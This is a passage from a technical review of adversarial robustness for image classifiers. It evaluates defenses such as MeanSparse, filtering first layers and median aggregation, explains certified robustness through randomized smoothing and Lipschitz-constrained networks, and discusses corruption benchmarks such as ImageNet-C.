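The first uses the gradient-free Square Attack, under which accuracy rose from 57.4% to 60.3% with α = 0.20. This is weak evidence of a real effect. Gradient-based attacks reduced the same protected network's accuracy to 50.4%, so Square Attack missed many adversarial examples. A flat zone can also hide the effect of the small random changes that Square Attack uses to search by trial and error.

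The second test is an adaptive attack, which chooses the perturbation δ to maximise

L(f(x + δ), y) − λ Σ_i ‖m_i ⊙ (z_i − z_i^δ)‖.

Here z_i and z_i^δ are the clean and perturbed activations entering the i-th MeanSparse step, and m_i is 1 for activations that start in the flat zone and 0 for the rest. The penalty steers the attack towards activations that MeanSparse doesn't change. With α = 0.20, the penalty lowered accuracy from 53.89% to 53.56%, still above the 51.56% for the network without MeanSparse.

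This attack discourages pushing values out of the flat zone, even though MeanSparse enlarges a perturbation when they leave it. It is also weaker than the standard version of PGD in AutoAttack, which had already reduced the same network's accuracy to 50.37%.

BPDA is the obvious alternative. Even the simplest substitute for MeanSparse, the identity function, is a good approximation, since MeanSparse never moves a value by more than ασ. Amini and colleagues report no such test, but RobustBench lists one. In that test, the leading CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks with MeanSparse were slightly less accurate than the same networks without it under AutoAttack.

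The ImageNet gain looks doubtful for another reason. Amini and colleagues also tested Swin-L with 50 steps of ordinary PGD, which should be a weaker attack than AutoAttack. Without MeanSparse it was weaker, and accuracy was 61.42% under PGD and 59.56% under AutoAttack. With MeanSparse, accuracy was lower under PGD (61.78%) than under AutoAttack (62.12%). Unless the two tests used slightly different settings, AutoAttack missed adversarial examples that the simpler attack found. MeanSparse's gain on Swin-L is 0.4 points under PGD, compared with 2.6 under AutoAttack.

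### A first layer that filters noise

Other researchers change only the first layer, so that less of the perturbation reaches later layers. In *First Line of Defense*, Suresh, Nayak and Kalyani (2025) choose the structure of this layer in advance and let ordinary training set its weights. The layer has 256 filters instead of 16, each filter covers 15 × 15 pixels instead of 3 × 3, and a max-pooling step replaces each value with the largest in its 5 × 5 neighbourhood.

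A filter that combines 225 pixels can average out scattered noise better than one that combines nine. Max pooling outputs the largest value in each region, so changing a smaller value has no effect unless it becomes the largest. Its output doesn't jump when that happens, as it can with k-winners-take-all, because the two values are equal when one overtakes the other. Max pooling also can't enlarge a perturbation as measured by the L∞ norm.

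Suresh and colleagues tested each ingredient on a ResNet-20 for CIFAR-10, with 40 steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255.

| First layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.26% | 27.22% |
| More filters | 91.16% | 29.91% |
| Max pooling | 88.35% | 45.37% |
| Larger filters | 85.68% | 45.54% |
| Larger filters and more of them | 86.64% | 40.12% |
| All three | 83.09% | 59.93% |

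AutoAttack reduced the full version's accuracy to 55.14%, still far above the original network's 12.41%. On four of the five CIFAR networks with the new layer, accuracy was slightly higher under PGD than under a one-step attack, which can be a sign of masking. However, the differences are at most 1.3 points, and at such a small budget a single step is already close to the best attack.

The main reason for caution is that the layer was tested against perturbations of at most 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit. Suresh and colleagues describe it as competitive with adversarial training, but their comparison network was trained on one-step attacks at 8/255 and tested at 1/255. That network had 70.31% clean accuracy and 36.47% accuracy under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 of Amini and colleagues is a fairer comparison. It is larger than the network with the layer but has similar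 clean accuracy (84.59%), and it kept 81.10% accuracy at 1/255 under the strongest parts of AutoAttack.

Suresh and colleagues explain the gain using the ratio of the brightest value in the input to the size of the perturbation after the first block of layers, which rose from 22.7 to 89.9 with the new layer. This measure is flawed because a layer that divided every activation by ten would raise the ratio tenfold without making the network any more robust. To show that the layer filters noise, they would need to compare the perturbation with the differences between classes at the same point in the network.

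On ImageNet the layer gave no robustness by itself. After one-step adversarial training, accuracy under AutoAttack was 52.95% with the layer and 1.05% without it. The network without the layer had 42.36% accuracy under a one-step attack, so its low AutoAttack accuracy suggests that one-step training failed. The layer may have prevented that failure, which would be useful but is a different benefit from filtering out perturbations.

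### Replacing sums with medians

Hou, Torkamani and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Reprogramming for Representation Learning*, alter the basic calculation in every layer. A unit multiplies D inputs by D weights and adds the products, z = Σ a_d x_d. The same z is also the number that minimises

Σ (z/D − a_d x_d)²,

which makes z/D the average of the products. Squaring gives extreme products a strong pull on the average. If we minimise the absolute differences |z/D − a_d x_d| instead, z/D becomes the median.

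Suppose the products are 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, which add up to 10. If a perturbation raises the 3 to 13, the sum rises to 20, but five times the median is still 10. But an L∞ attacker can change every input a little. If every product rises by 1, both the sum and five times the median rise by 5. The median can also discard real evidence. If the products are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, the sum is 10 and the median is 0.

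Computing exact medians throughout a network would be awkward, so Hou and colleagues approximate them. They start with the ordinary sum and repeat the update

z ← D · Σ w_d a_d x_d / Σ w_d, with w_d = 1/|a_d x_d − z/D|,

which gives less weight to products far from the current centre. They then mix the result with the ordinary sum, using a share λ of the sum and 1 − λ of the robust version. They tried three ways of setting up the network. One keeps the trained weights and a fixed λ, another trains only a separate λ for each layer, and the third retrains everything for a few epochs. The table shows a narrow ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under PGD.

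| Version | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sums | 67.89% | 41.46% | 16.99% | 3.17% |
| λ = 0.9, no training | 59.23% | 40.03% | 23.05% | 8.71% |
| λ = 0.8, no training | 40.79% | 28.32% | 20.27% | 13.70% |
| λ trained | 69.08% | 44.09% | 24.94% | 12.63% |
| Everything trained | 71.79% | 50.89% | 39.58% | 30.03% |

The untrained versions gain nothing at 8/255, but Hou and colleagues got better results with a small three-layer digit classifier. Under a one-step attack with a budget of 0.1, λ = 0.6 raised its accuracy from 2.6% to 49.0% and lowered clean accuracy by less than three points. They suggest that estimation errors add up in deeper networks, and a median that discards rare but important products would produce such errors.

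The fully trained version has the best figures, but they fall suspiciously slowly as the budget grows. The network is still 30% accurate at 32/255, where an attacker can move each colour value by an eighth of its full range in either direction. Amini and colleagues' ResNet-18, which is eight times as wide, falls from 49.1% at 8/255 to 12.0% at 16/255. The update may cause some gradient masking, because its weights become very large when a product is close to the centre, so the gradient can change sharply between neighbouring images. An evaluator could replace the update with the ordinary sum in the backward pass, or average gradients over nearby images as Tramèr and colleagues did for k-winners-take-all.

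Hou and colleagues ran AutoAttack on a full-width ResNet-18. With their method, the network kept 52.60% accuracy under attack and had 80.43% clean accuracy. Their best comparison method kept 46.90% under attack, and their plain adversarially trained network kept 42.14%. The plain ReLU version that Amini and colleagues trained did better than that plain network, with 47.8% under the PGD parts of AutoAttack and 83.6% clean accuracy. Compared with Amini and colleagues' baseline, Hou and colleagues' method gains about five points under attack and loses about three points of clean accuracy. This would be the largest gain in this area if it held up against an attack designed for the method.

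### Preserving distances

A learned alternative is to leave the calculation alone and add a condition to the training loss. Beshkov, Verhellen and Lepperød (2022), in *Isometric Representations in Neural Networks Improve Robustness*, asked the network to keep the distances between images of the same class. For a batch of N images, their extra loss term is

(β/N²) Σ (‖x_i − x_j‖ − ‖Φ(x_i) − Φ(x_j)‖)², summed over pairs with the same label,

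where Φ(x) is the representation just before the final classification and β sets the weight of the term. Ordinary training tends to pull all images of a class close together. With the extra term, two sevens that differ a lot as pictures also differ a lot in the representation. The network remains free to move different classes apart.

A map that preserves distances has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so it can't enlarge a perturbation. Beshkov and colleagues regard this as the likely source of robustness. But the loss term covers only pairs of training images with the same label. An attacker moves an image towards another class or in directions where no training images lie, and the term does not restrict the network there. Such a map can't shrink perturbations either. Beshkov and colleagues concede that if ordinary networks already have a smaller Lipschitz constant almost everywhere, the improvement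 needs another explanation.

They tested networks with four layers of 100 units on MNIST digits against one-step attacks and ten-step PGD. Accuracy under both attacks improved markedly as β grew, but clean accuracy fell from 97.0% without the term to 95.9% at β = 1 and 88.2% at β = 10.

The PGD attack could change each pixel by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. With that budget, no classifier can do better than guessing against a perfect attack. Beshkov and colleagues varied the step size from 0.01 to 1. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.1, but ten steps of 0.05 or more can use the whole budget. If accuracy stays above guessing at those larger step sizes, the attack has missed adversarial examples. The idea still needs to be tested on photographs, with a smaller budget and a longer attack.

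### Combining several resolutions and layers

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan made a much larger claim: a network without adversarial training reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, close to or above the best adversarially trained networks. They gave the classifier several copies of each image at different resolutions, with added noise and small shifts. They also trained simple classifiers on the activations of intermediate layers and combined their predictions through a rule that prevents one very confident layer from determining the result.

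Their argument for combining layers was that a perturbation made to fool the final layer often leaves the intermediate layers' answers correct. But such a perturbation targets only part of the system. An attacker who knows about the combination can search for perturbations that fool enough layers at once, and the experiment provides little evidence about how hard those are to find.

Zhang and colleagues re-evaluated the defence later that year. They found that its random noise and its rule for combining answers severely masked the gradients. They reduced accuracy to below 15% on both datasets with standard adaptive methods. RobustBench would have excluded the network because of its random steps, so the AutoAttack figures were not comparable with the leaderboard's.

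The original claim had seemed more convincing because, when Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked their network, the perturbations looked like the target class instead of noise. Researchers had come to associate such perturbations with robust networks, but Zhang and colleagues' result means they don't guarantee robustness.

### The features that adversarial training learns

That association comes from adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training changes the activations too, although nobody writes down a rule for them, and Engstrom and colleagues studied the resulting representation in 2019. They recorded the activations R(x) that an image x produced in the last layer before the scores. Then they started from a different image, or from noise, and adjusted its pixels to minimise

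‖R(x′) − R(x)‖.

An ordinary network gave x′ nearly the same activations as x, even though x′ still looked like the starting picture. When the network was adversarially trained, x′ came to look like x. Engstrom and colleagues therefore call the robust representation approximately invertible, since its activations are enough to recover a recognisable version of the picture. Adjusting an image to raise a single activation in the robust network also produced shapes that people could recognise.

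Ilyas and colleagues used the same matching procedure to build their "robust" training set, but it can also be used as an attack. An ordinary network can give two very different pictures the same activations, and a small perturbation to a picture of a cat is often enough to give it the activations of a dog. Tramèr and colleagues defeated several defences this way. They point out, citing Engstrom and colleagues, that matching activations is hard in an adversarially trained network, and that the attack would probably fail against one.

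These results suggest that designed rules have struggled because they must identify fragile evidence by a property that is easy to compute. MeanSparse uses closeness to the mean, activation pruning uses size, and the filtering first layer uses spatial detail. Each property may be correlated with fragility, but only imperfectly, since a small activation can be robust and a large one fragile. Adversarial training instead uses attacks on the network to find which evidence can be overturned within the perturbation budget, and changes the weights accordingly.

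Learning a transformation from data isn't enough to make a network robust without adversarial training. Liao and colleagues' fixed cosine transform, for example, gave more robustness than a trainable layer of the same size, probably because networks learn to use any evidence that improves clean accuracy during ordinary training. A designed operation is probably most useful as a limit on what a network can learn, with adversarial training setting the weights within that limit. Xie and colleagues' denoising blocks and the fully trained version of Hou and colleagues' network both work this way.

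## Can the robustness be proved?

For some networks, researchers can prove that no perturbation below a certain size changes the answer on a given image. Denoising the input has made these proofs much stronger, but most still cover smaller perturbations than the standard attacks use.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate for a classifier g at an image x is a radius R with a proof that g(x + δ) = g(x) for every perturbation δ of size R or less. A stronger attack therefore can't overturn a valid certificate, even if the attacker knows the weights, whereas stronger attacks did overturn the robustness claims for most hand-designed filters. The guarantee holds only for the norm, the radius and the exact classifier in the proof.

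Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a network labels a dog "cat", the certificate means only that it also labels every slightly altered version of the image "cat". Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. True robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under an attack.

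Checking exactly whether an ordinary network is robust is impractical when the network is large. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter noted in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no exact method had worked on networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Approximate methods are faster, but they can fail to certify an image even when the network is robust at that image. The alternative is to build a classifier whose robustness is easier to prove.

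### Voting over noisy copies

Cohen and colleagues turn any classifier f into a new classifier g by taking a vote. They add random Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classify each copy with f, and answer with the most common label. In symbols,

g(x) = the class c that maximises P(f(x + η) = c),

where each number in η is random with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. This method is called randomised smoothing.

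Suppose f labels a share p of the noisy copies "cat". An attacker who moves the image by δ also moves the cloud of noisy copies by δ. If δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share labeled "cat" can't change much.

To find the most it can change, we look for the worst possible f that still labels a share p of the original cloud "cat". Cohen and colleagues proved that this f has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ, with all the "cat" copies on the side away from the attacker's move. The share of "cat" after the move is then

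Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal random number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. "Cat" wins the vote as long as this share is above one half, which means as long as ‖δ‖ is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

For example, if p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16 in the L2 norm.

That radius doesn't cover the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, that budget allows a box of perturbations whose corners are at an L2 distance of 1.74 from the image, outside the certified ball. The largest box that fits inside the ball has a budget of a little over 5/255. To certify the full 8/255 with the same noise, f would have to give the same label on at least 99.975% of the noisy copies.

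If p is all we know about f, the formula can't be improved, because for any perturbation longer than R, some classifier with the same p changes its answer. A real network is usually not the worst case, so it may be robust to perturbations much longer than R. If f is linear, R is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

### What the vote costs

No one can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it.

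1. Classify 100 noisy copies and pick the most common label.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and R. Otherwise abstain.

The guarantee is therefore probabilistic. Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so a test on 10,000 images could produce about ten invalid certificates.

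The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p is only 0.001^(1/n). That gives a maximum radius of about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000, so a hundred times as much computation increases the maximum by only about half. With 100,000 copies, certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet.

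A prediction without a certificate needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, an ImageNet prediction took 0.15 seconds. The system abstained on 12% of ordinary images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can make it abstain more often by choosing a perturbation just inside the certified radius, where the vote is nearly tied.

The certificate applies to the vote over all possible noise, which is similar to the averaged classifier that Du and colleagues attacked in their tests of purifiers. If an attacker knew the exact noise in the few copies used for one prediction, the proof wouldn't rule out a perturbation aimed at those copies.

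More noise allows a larger certified radius but makes images harder to recognise. The ImageNet classifier that Cohen and colleagues trained with σ = 0.25 had 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With σ = 1.0, clean accuracy was 44%, and certified accuracy was 12% at a radius of 3.0.

The proof assumes the same noise at x and at x + δ, so choosing σ separately for each image can invalidate it. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023) explain in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* that an earlier method, ANCER, produces invalid certificates when it adjusts the noise to each image without an extra correction.

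### Denoising before the vote

Most pretrained classifiers do badly in such a vote because they have never seen images with so much noise. With σ = 0.25, a typical change to a colour value is 64 levels out of 255. Cohen and colleagues solved this by training f on noisy images. The other solution is to put a transformation T between the noise and the classifier, so that the vote is over

f(T(x + η)).

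The theorem holds for any function, so it applies to f and T together. The certificate is still valid if T rounds its input, makes random choices or has no usable gradient. T also has an easier task than a purifier, because it only has to remove Gaussian noise that the designer added from a known distribution, not a perturbation that an attacker chose.

Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, placed a trained denoiser in front of an unchanged ResNet-50. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5 from 4% to 33% when they could use the classifier's gradients to train the denoiser, and to 31% when they had to train it on substitute classifiers instead. Gradient masking can't explain this improvement because the certificates don't rely on an attack.

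Salman and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, training the denoiser to preserve the label f gives the clean image worked better than training it to reproduce the original pixels as closely as possible. At a radius of 0.25, certified accuracy was 56%, compared with 7% without a denoiser and 59% for a classifier trained on noisy images.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a pretrained diffusion model. A diffusion model expects a particular mixture of image and noise at each time t, so they choose the t for which

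σ² = (1 − ᾱ_t)/ᾱ_t,

where ᾱ_t is the share from DiffPure's formula. They multiply the noisy image by √ᾱ_t, denoise it and classify the result. These diffusion models use colour values from −1 to 1, so the radius has to be halved to apply to values from 0 to 1.

Carlini and colleagues denoise in one step, whereas DiffPure takes 100. One step is much faster, and pretrained classifiers were also more accurate on the resulting images. They suggest that repeated denoising loses information about the original image because each step adds fresh noise. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also found that extra denoising steps lower clean accuracy on ImageNet.

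The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with the clean accuracy of the same classifier in brackets.

| Method | L2 radius 0.5 | L2 radius 1.0 | L2 radius 2.0 | L2 radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 19% (57%) | 12% (44%) |
| Trained denoiser (Salman and colleagues) | 33% (60%) | 14% (38%) | not given | not given |
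| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |
| Best earlier result in Carlini and colleagues' comparison | 57.0% | 44.6% | 30.4% | 23.4% |

The diffusion denoiser is far ahead at small radii but falls behind at large ones. Carlini and colleagues write that it outperforms specially trained classifiers up to a radius of 2.0, but an earlier method is slightly ahead at that radius in their own figures. Large radii need so much noise that much of the denoised picture is probably guesswork. With σ = 1.0, the typical noise is as large as the whole range of colour values.

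Part of the gain also comes from extra training data and a stronger classifier, which has 88.6% accuracy without noise. On CIFAR-10, the same approach with a fine-tuned classifier reached 79.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5, with 91.2% clean accuracy. The best earlier method with extra data reached 74.9% and 63.4% at those radii. The improvement at 0.5 is about two points, compared with 14 points on ImageNet.

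*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) argues that diffusion models estimate the added noise inaccurately, so the denoised images differ from those the classifier was trained on. The paper trains the classifier to tolerate these errors and claims the best certified accuracy so far under the L2 norm on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The theorem also applies to a majority vote over many runs of DiffPure, since DiffPure starts by adding Gaussian noise. But on CIFAR-10 the noise has a σ of only about 0.16 on the 0 to 1 scale. Even if 100,000 runs all gave the same label, the certified radius would be about 0.6. Certifying the corners of the 8/255 box would need a radius of more than ten times σ, which no feasible number of runs could provide. The theorem therefore can't confirm the roughly 42% accuracy that DiffPure kept under attack at 8/255, though that accuracy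 may be real.

### Projecting onto fewer dimensions

A projection Π keeps the part of an image that lies in a chosen subspace and deletes the rest. If the subspace contains most of the image, projecting a noisy copy removes much of the noise and little of the content. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ has a typical length of σ√n in *n* dimensions but only σ√r after projection onto *r* dimensions, so the classifier may tolerate a larger σ.

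Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*, used PCA to keep 200 of the 1,024 dimensions in each colour channel of CIFAR-10. They combined the projection with smoothing and adversarial training. Certifying at least 35% of images at an L2 radius of 1.0 limited clean accuracy to about 65% with the projection and about 50% without it. At very small radii, the method worked better without the projection, because deleting dimensions loses some information.

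Pfrommer and colleagues make more of the deleted dimensions. If U is a matrix whose columns are the directions the classifier keeps, and the vote in the smaller space has a certified radius of R, then the answer stays the same for every δ with

‖Uᵀδ‖ ≤ R.

This region is a cylinder instead of a ball. With R = 0.5, for example, it includes a perturbation of length 10 if the component in the directions the classifier keeps has length at most 0.5. But a perturbation of length 0.6 that lies entirely in those directions is outside the region, so the guaranteed L2 radius is still 0.5.

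On CIFAR-10, projecting from 3,072 dimensions to 450 gave certified regions with a median volume of 10⁻³¹⁷⁵, compared with 10⁻⁴³⁷⁷ for ordinary smoothing. Clean accuracy was 85.8% with the projection and 87.8% with ordinary smoothing. Volume in 3,072 dimensions is so sensitive to length that a ball with 1,202 orders of magnitude more volume has a radius only about 2.5 times as large. The certified radii in the smaller space were similar to those of ordinary smoothing, so certified accuracy at a fixed L2 radius needn't improve.

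The projection removes a real weakness. Pfrommer and colleagues attacked an ordinary classifier using only directions in which CIFAR-10 images vary little. With perturbations about four times as large as those of unrestricted PGD, these attacks succeeded about as often. Changes in these directions don't affect the projected classifier. An attacker limited to the usual perturbation size would still do better using the remaining directions.

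### From L2 to L∞

A low-dimensional projection can also improve the conversion of an L2 certificate into an L∞ certificate. Let κ be the greatest L2 length that Πδ can have when no number in δ exceeds 1. An L2 radius of R then guarantees an L∞ radius of

R/κ.

Without a projection, κ is √n, or about 55.4 for a CIFAR-10 image. With a projection onto r dimensions, κ is between √r and √n, depending on the subspace. Awasthi and colleagues searched for subspaces with a small κ and proved that theirs had a κ of at most 30.22. With that bound, an L2 radius of 1.16 gives an L∞ radius of 0.038, compared with 0.021 without a projection.

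However, this L∞ radius limits changes to the image's DCT coefficients, not its pixels. In pixel space, an attacker can brighten every pixel by ε. Any projection that keeps the overall brightness also keeps this perturbation, whose length is ε√n, so κ stays at 55.4. In the DCT, a single coefficient represents the overall brightness of a channel, so an attacker who can change each coefficient by only ε can hardly change that brightness.

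Awasthi and colleagues argue that limits on DCT coefficients correspond better to what people can see. Under this norm, their certified accuracy on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 was higher with the projection than without it. But an L∞ radius of 0.038 in DCT coefficients doesn't certify robustness to pixel changes of up to 8/255, even though 0.038 is the larger number. They also cite proofs that smoothing can't avoid the factor of √n for pixels in the worst case.

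### Limiting the sensitivity of every layer

The internal counterpart of smoothing is to build a network that can't enlarge a perturbation at any layer. The margin rule then gives a certificate directly, because the designer knows the sensitivity L in advance. If a network is a chain of layers, its sensitivity is at most the product of theirs:

L ≤ L₁ · L₂ · … · L_K.

This bound is too loose to be useful for an ordinary network. If each of 20 layers can double the length of a perturbation, the bound is about a million, even though there may be no perturbation that doubles at every layer. Most designs therefore limit the sensitivity of every layer to 1, which also limits the sensitivity of the whole network to 1.

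The certificate under the L2 norm is

R = (highest score − second-highest score)/(L√2).

The factor √2 arises because the attacker does best by lowering one score and raising the other by the same amount. If L is 1 and the scores are 0.9 and 0.4, the radius is about 0.35. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) states the same kind of result for other norms.

This certificate takes one pass through the network and can't fail because of random sampling. Training can't produce a misleadingly large margin by scaling up all the scores, since that would break the limit on L. The limit also holds for every possible input, unlike the extra loss term of Beshkov and colleagues.

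It is difficult to limit a network's sensitivity without making it too weak to classify well. Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their inputs without changing the distances between them. Layers that shrank distances would also shrink the differences between classes, so the margins would get smaller with each layer.

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report the best certified accuracies I know of for this kind of network. They train the orthogonal matrices directly, and they combine neighbouring pixels by shifting some activations to neighbouring positions instead of using the usual convolutions. They prove that a filter applied to one channel preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with a change of sign. The table compares their CIFAR-10 networks with BRONet, a leading design from 2025.

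| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified, L2 radius 0.14 | Certified, L2 radius 0.28 | Certified, L2 radius 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt, original training images | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, with synthetic images | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, with synthetic images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The larger LipNeXt has more than seven times as many parameters as BRONet. It improves clean accuracy by 5.5 points, but certified accuracy at the largest radius by only 1.3 points. Synthetic training images made a bigger difference at that radius than the new design did.

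On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues' LipNeXt with two billion parameters has 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 and 57.0% clean accuracy. BRONet reaches 40.7% certified accuracy, but it was trained with synthetic images and LipNeXt wasn't. Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser is much more accurate on ImageNet. At a radius of 1.0, it has 54.3% certified and 77.1% clean accuracy, compared with 22.4% and 41.0% for a separately trained LipNeXt. However, Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each image to get the smoothing certificates, while LipNeXt needs one pass.

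### Comparing certified and attacked accuracy

Certified accuracy is usually well below accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, smoothing with a diffusion denoiser has 65.5% certified accuracy, while the leading adversarially trained network that Amini and colleagues used as their L2 baseline has 84.97% accuracy under AutoAttack.

These figures come from different classifiers, so true robust accuracy needn't lie between them. The adversarially trained network may simply be more robust. To bound a classifier's robust accuracy from both sides, an evaluator has to certify and attack that classifier on the same images, with the same norm and budget. If such a test gave 65% certified accuracy and 75% accuracy under attack, 10% of the images would have survived the attack without being certified. For each of these, either the attack missed an adversarial example, or the classifier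 is robust and the proof is too weak to show it.

For smoothing, both measurements should also use the same vote, because an attack on a single noisy copy tests a different classifier from the one in the certificate. If the vote is too close or the number of copies is too small, certified accuracy will be too low, but this won't make a fragile classifier look robust, as a weak attack can.

We can convert an L2 certificate into an L∞ one by dividing the radius by √n. Carlini and colleagues' best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L2 radius of 1.0 was 35.5%, so at least that share of images is certified for an L∞ budget of 4.6/255. Bartoldson and colleagues' network keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack at the larger budget of 8/255.

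The gap is wider on ImageNet. Changing all 150,528 input values by the usual 4/255 produces a perturbation of L2 length 6.1, twice the largest radius in the ImageNet table above. An L2 radius of 0.5, at which the diffusion denoiser reaches 71.1%, guarantees robustness only to L∞ changes of up to a third of one colour level.

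## Does re-representation help against ordinary noise and image corruption?

Changing how a network represents images can make it much better at handling one kind of corruption, but often makes it worse at handling another. For example, filters that discard fine detail help with blur but make fog harder to handle. The broadest gains on standard tests have come from varied training images and larger networks, not from fixed transformations of the input.

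Adversarial robustness is about the worst case, while corruption robustness is an average. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define it as

E[P(f(c(x)) = y)], averaged over corruptions c,

where c is a corruption such as blur or snow, weighted by how often it occurs. Nobody searches for the worst perturbation, so the test needs no gradients and gradient masking can't inflate the score.

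Choosing which corruptions to test is hard because no one knows how often fog, a dirty lens or a faulty sensor will affect a particular camera. Researchers therefore use a fixed list of artificial corruptions, but a network that does well on the list may still fail on the corruptions that occur in use.

### ImageNet-C

The usual benchmark for image corruption is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich made it by applying 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. The corruptions are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four weather effects (snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness) and four digital effects (changes in contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). They discourage training on these corruptions because earlier researchers had found that a network trained on one type of blur isn't necessarily robust to others.

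Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark compares a network's errors with those of AlexNet. If E(s, c) is the error rate for corruption c at severity s, the corruption error is

CE(c) = Σ E(s, c) / Σ E_AlexNet(s, c), summed over the five severities.

The mean corruption error (mCE) is a model's corruption error averaged over all 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet has an mCE of 100, and lower is better. On images with Gaussian noise, for example, AlexNet's average error rate is 88.6%. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80 for this noise, which means its error rate is 80% of AlexNet's, or about 71%.

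A network can lower its mCE just by becoming more accurate on clean images, so Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error first. ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7 but a relative mCE of 105, which means it loses slightly more accuracy than AlexNet does when images are corrupted.

*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) points out that ImageNet-C's corruptions don't include occlusions, translations or rotations. Hendrycks and Dietterich also saved the images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so every test includes a little compression.

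"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" tests two input transformations. The first evens out the contrast within each part of the image. Training ResNet-50 for five more epochs on the transformed images lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 74.5 and its clean error very slightly. The second is non-local means, the filter that Xie and colleagues built into their feature denoising blocks. It raised the mCE to 82.1, even though its strength was set by an automatic estimate of the noise.

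Hendrycks and Dietterich suspect that the denoising filter removed subtle detail from images without noise, so that losses on other corruptions outweighed the gain on noise. They describe retraining only for the contrast method, so the results may differ partly because ResNet-50 had not seen denoised images in training.

### Low and high frequencies

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) explain many of these gains and losses in terms of frequency. A Fourier transform, like the cosine transform in JPEG, describes an image as a sum of waves. Low frequencies represent broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies represent fine detail.

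To find out which waves a network is sensitive to, Yin and colleagues added them to test images one at a time:

x̃ = x + r · v · U(i, j).

Here U(i, j) is a wave with L2 length 1 and frequencies i and j, r is randomly +1 or −1, and v is the L2 length of the perturbation, which was 4 for CIFAR-10. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training and training on noisy images made networks much more robust at high frequencies but slightly less robust at the lowest.

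They also trained networks with a filter in front. The low-pass filter keeps the 15 × 15 lowest of the 32 × 32 frequencies in a CIFAR-10 image, and the high-pass filter removes only the very lowest ones. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark. The last column is for a network trained without a filter but with AutoAugment, which applies a varied mixture of transformations to the training images.

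| Test images | No filter | Low-pass filter | High-pass filter | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.26% | 92.35% | 93.78% | 96.93% |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 87.70% | 47.35% | 76.21% |
| Pixelation | 73.17% | 91.56% | 62.34% | 70.66% |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 74.47% | 53.74% | 78.34% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 81.91% | 88.11% | 94.63% |
| Contrast | 82.25% | 69.17% | 78.06% | 95.26% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.28% | 82.99% | 67.54% | 86.13% |

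The low-pass filter helps with blur because the network has learned to classify images without the detail that blur destroys. Random noise, however, adds energy at every frequency. If that energy is spread evenly, a filter that keeps 225 of 1,024 frequencies removes 78% of it, but the remaining noise still has 47% of the original L2 norm. This may be why accuracy on shot noise improves by only seven points.

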